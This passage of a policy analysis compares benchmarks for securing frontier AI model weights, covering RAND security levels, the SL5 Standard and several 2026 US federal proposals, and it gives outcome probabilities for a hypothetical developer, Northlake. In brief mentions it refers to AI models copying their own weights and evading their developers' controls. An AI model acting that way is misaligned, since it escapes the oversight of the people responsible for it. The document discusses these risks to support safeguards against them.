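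RAND's levels make these policies comparable because they describe attackers rather than one company's systems. Google DeepMind states its recommendations in RAND levels, Anthropic uses SL4 as a reference point, and the Financial Times's sources on the labs' security reviews placed both companies on the same scale. Because the Code refers signatories to RAND's study for their Model Reports, officials will probably find its levels the easiest way to compare companies.

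The levels are not binding on their own, since no official body certifies them and a company faces no penalty for missing one. The definition is also hard to test, because one assessor might take "could probably stop" a criminal group to mean a 55% chance and another might take it to mean 90%.

### The SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed attempt to turn one of RAND's levels into engineering requirements, and it covers the highest level. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a co-author listed only as Guy wrote it, and its first revision appeared in March 2026.

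The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. A small core team leads about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators. Security executives from the AI industry advise them separately. The task force wants frontier AI infrastructure to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the goal as protection that covers computer networks, buildings, insiders and suppliers together.

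The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay of NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue for frontier AI. It contains 43 controls in ten families, and the task force last updated it on 4 June 2026. The first revision focuses on facilities, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. A company that met all 43 controls might still not reach SL5, because other measures are still to come.

This order of work makes sense for a company planning a data centre. Suppose Northlake orders one in 2027, to open in 2029. It can add a new rule about software approvals in a week, but if it discovers in 2029 that the walls need shielding against radio eavesdropping, it may have to rebuild them. It also has to choose chips and start vetting staff well before the opening. Even a company that only intends to meet SL3 now could use the standard to avoid mistakes that would rule out SL5 later.

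Using NIST's catalogue also makes compliance easier to check, because many security assessors already know how to examine its controls. An agency could put the overlay into a contract without inventing a new system. But the standard is voluntary, and it is far above the leading labs' current level of security. A team whose company is still working towards SL3 first needs a specification for SL3 or SL4, which the SL5 overlay was not written to provide.

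### Federal proposals that could change the answer

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Most would require developers to disclose, report and undergo audits, but would let them decide how strongly to protect their model weights.

The broadest is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it covers transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification organisations. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that these licensed auditors would check whether a company follows its own framework and whether its measures are adequate. The second check could matter a great deal for weights, because an Illinois auditor could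 confirm that Northlake reviews access "periodically", as promised, while a federal one could object that the reviews are too rare.

On weight security itself, the draft requires only studies. It would also extend until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking competition rules.

In July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with Trahan among the cosponsors, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would set national rules, varying with the developer's size, on audits, incident reports and risk assessment (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In late August, prompted by the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in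 September and add language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Containment rules would help prevent a model from copying its own weights, but would do less to prevent a person from stealing them.

Senators have considered stronger powers. In September their negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care could produce a security standard, because courts would have to decide what a careful developer does, but that would take years of lawsuits. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria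 Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the plan as principles for future laws and executive action, so it is not yet a bill.

Two developers have made their own proposals. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026)). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Weak protection of a model's weights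 would therefore not be enough by itself to block it. Evaluators, whom the labs may pay, would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft, including its wording on state laws.

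OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, also from October, urges governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. It would extend this duty to companies that host models, companies that build services on them, and users. Including hosts would close a gap for Northlake, which keeps its weights in a rented data centre and can currently impose security requirements on the landlord only by contract. But a duty to "secure" a system doesn't specify which attackers it must withstand, and neither does the word "adequate" in the AI Act.

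*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, is the proposal most likely to produce a new benchmark. Under it, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and publish both within six months. The levels would be modeled on how the government classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

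That design would do well on the first three tests, and on the fourth if the agencies revised the levels as models improved. Foreign regulators might still hesitate to accept American examiners' findings, and the government would have to hire people who can judge a data centre's defences. Six months is also very little time for several agencies to agree on the levels. The paper does not address state laws.

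| Proposal | What it would do about security | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Studies of weight security; auditors judge whether measures are adequate | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments | Aims to replace a patchwork with national standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators; power to block models that pose an imminent risk | Overrides some laws; wording under revision |
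| OpenAI's proposal | A duty on developers, hosts and users to secure their systems | Calls for harmonised frameworks |
| November 2026 framework | Government hazard levels with matching safeguards; resident examiners | Not addressed |

The Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether SB 53's security clause survives could therefore depend on the disputed meaning of "unreleased". If the word means models not yet on sale, the clause concerns development and would probably be overridden. If it covers all weights that are not public, California could argue that part of the clause concerns deployed models and survives.

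In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its override of state law would make it harmful on balance. The override would sacrifice less on weight security than on many other subjects, because the states require no minimum level of security and the draft would replace much of their disclosure and auditing. The more serious problem is that states could not respond if federal auditors proved too lenient during those three years. New York's new office, for example, might lose the power to define what a "detailed" description of weight security must contain.

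Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Northlake should monitor any new versions but cannot design a data centre around them.

### The likeliest outcome and what would overturn it

Through the end of 2027, the leading Western developers will most likely build to the Code's measures and judge the result by RAND's SL3. The Code lists the measures to install and gives the AI Office a reason to ask about them. SL3 adds the level of protection that the Code doesn't specify, and it fits because it is meant to stop roughly the same attackers that the Code requires developers to defend against at a minimum. State laws will make parts of this public and enforceable without changing the engineering much.

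This outcome is roughly 65% likely. There is a 15% chance that a federal standard displaces it, and a 15% chance that no shared benchmark emerges and each company continues to use its own tiers. A harmonised standard has a 5% chance, mainly because there is so little time to write one. These figures are judgments, and the federal one is the least certain because it depends on Congress.

The forecast does not cover state attackers. SL4 has no agreed specification, and the SL5 standard covers only part of what SL5 requires. Northlake can build to SL3 with some confidence that regulators and customers will recognise it, and use the SL5 controls for buildings and hardware it will still own in 2029.

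The estimate would change most clearly if an American law or a widely used federal contract clause specified a minimum level of protection. A NIST overlay for developers of generative models would be an early sign of this, since agencies would then have a public text to put in their contracts. The estimate could also change without legislation if large customers, such as banks and cloud companies, began to demand proof of SL3 or SL4 before hosting or buying a model.

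In Europe, the AI Office could raise the benchmark by stating that leading developers must expect attacks by state-sponsored groups. The Code would stay in place, but SL3 would no longer satisfy it. Weak enforcement would lower the benchmark. If the Commission closed its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic without examining their security, or if several large signatories left the Code without consequence, companies would have less reason to choose the Code's measures over their own tiers.

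A confirmed theft of a leading model by a foreign government would probably change more than any of these. Companies and legislators would find it hard to defend a benchmark that stops criminals and dishonest employees but was never meant to stop foreign governments. People would then demand SL4 or SL5, and governments in a hurry would probably adopt whichever specification was closest to completion. At present that is the SL5 standard, although its planners do not expect anyone to reach that level before 2028.
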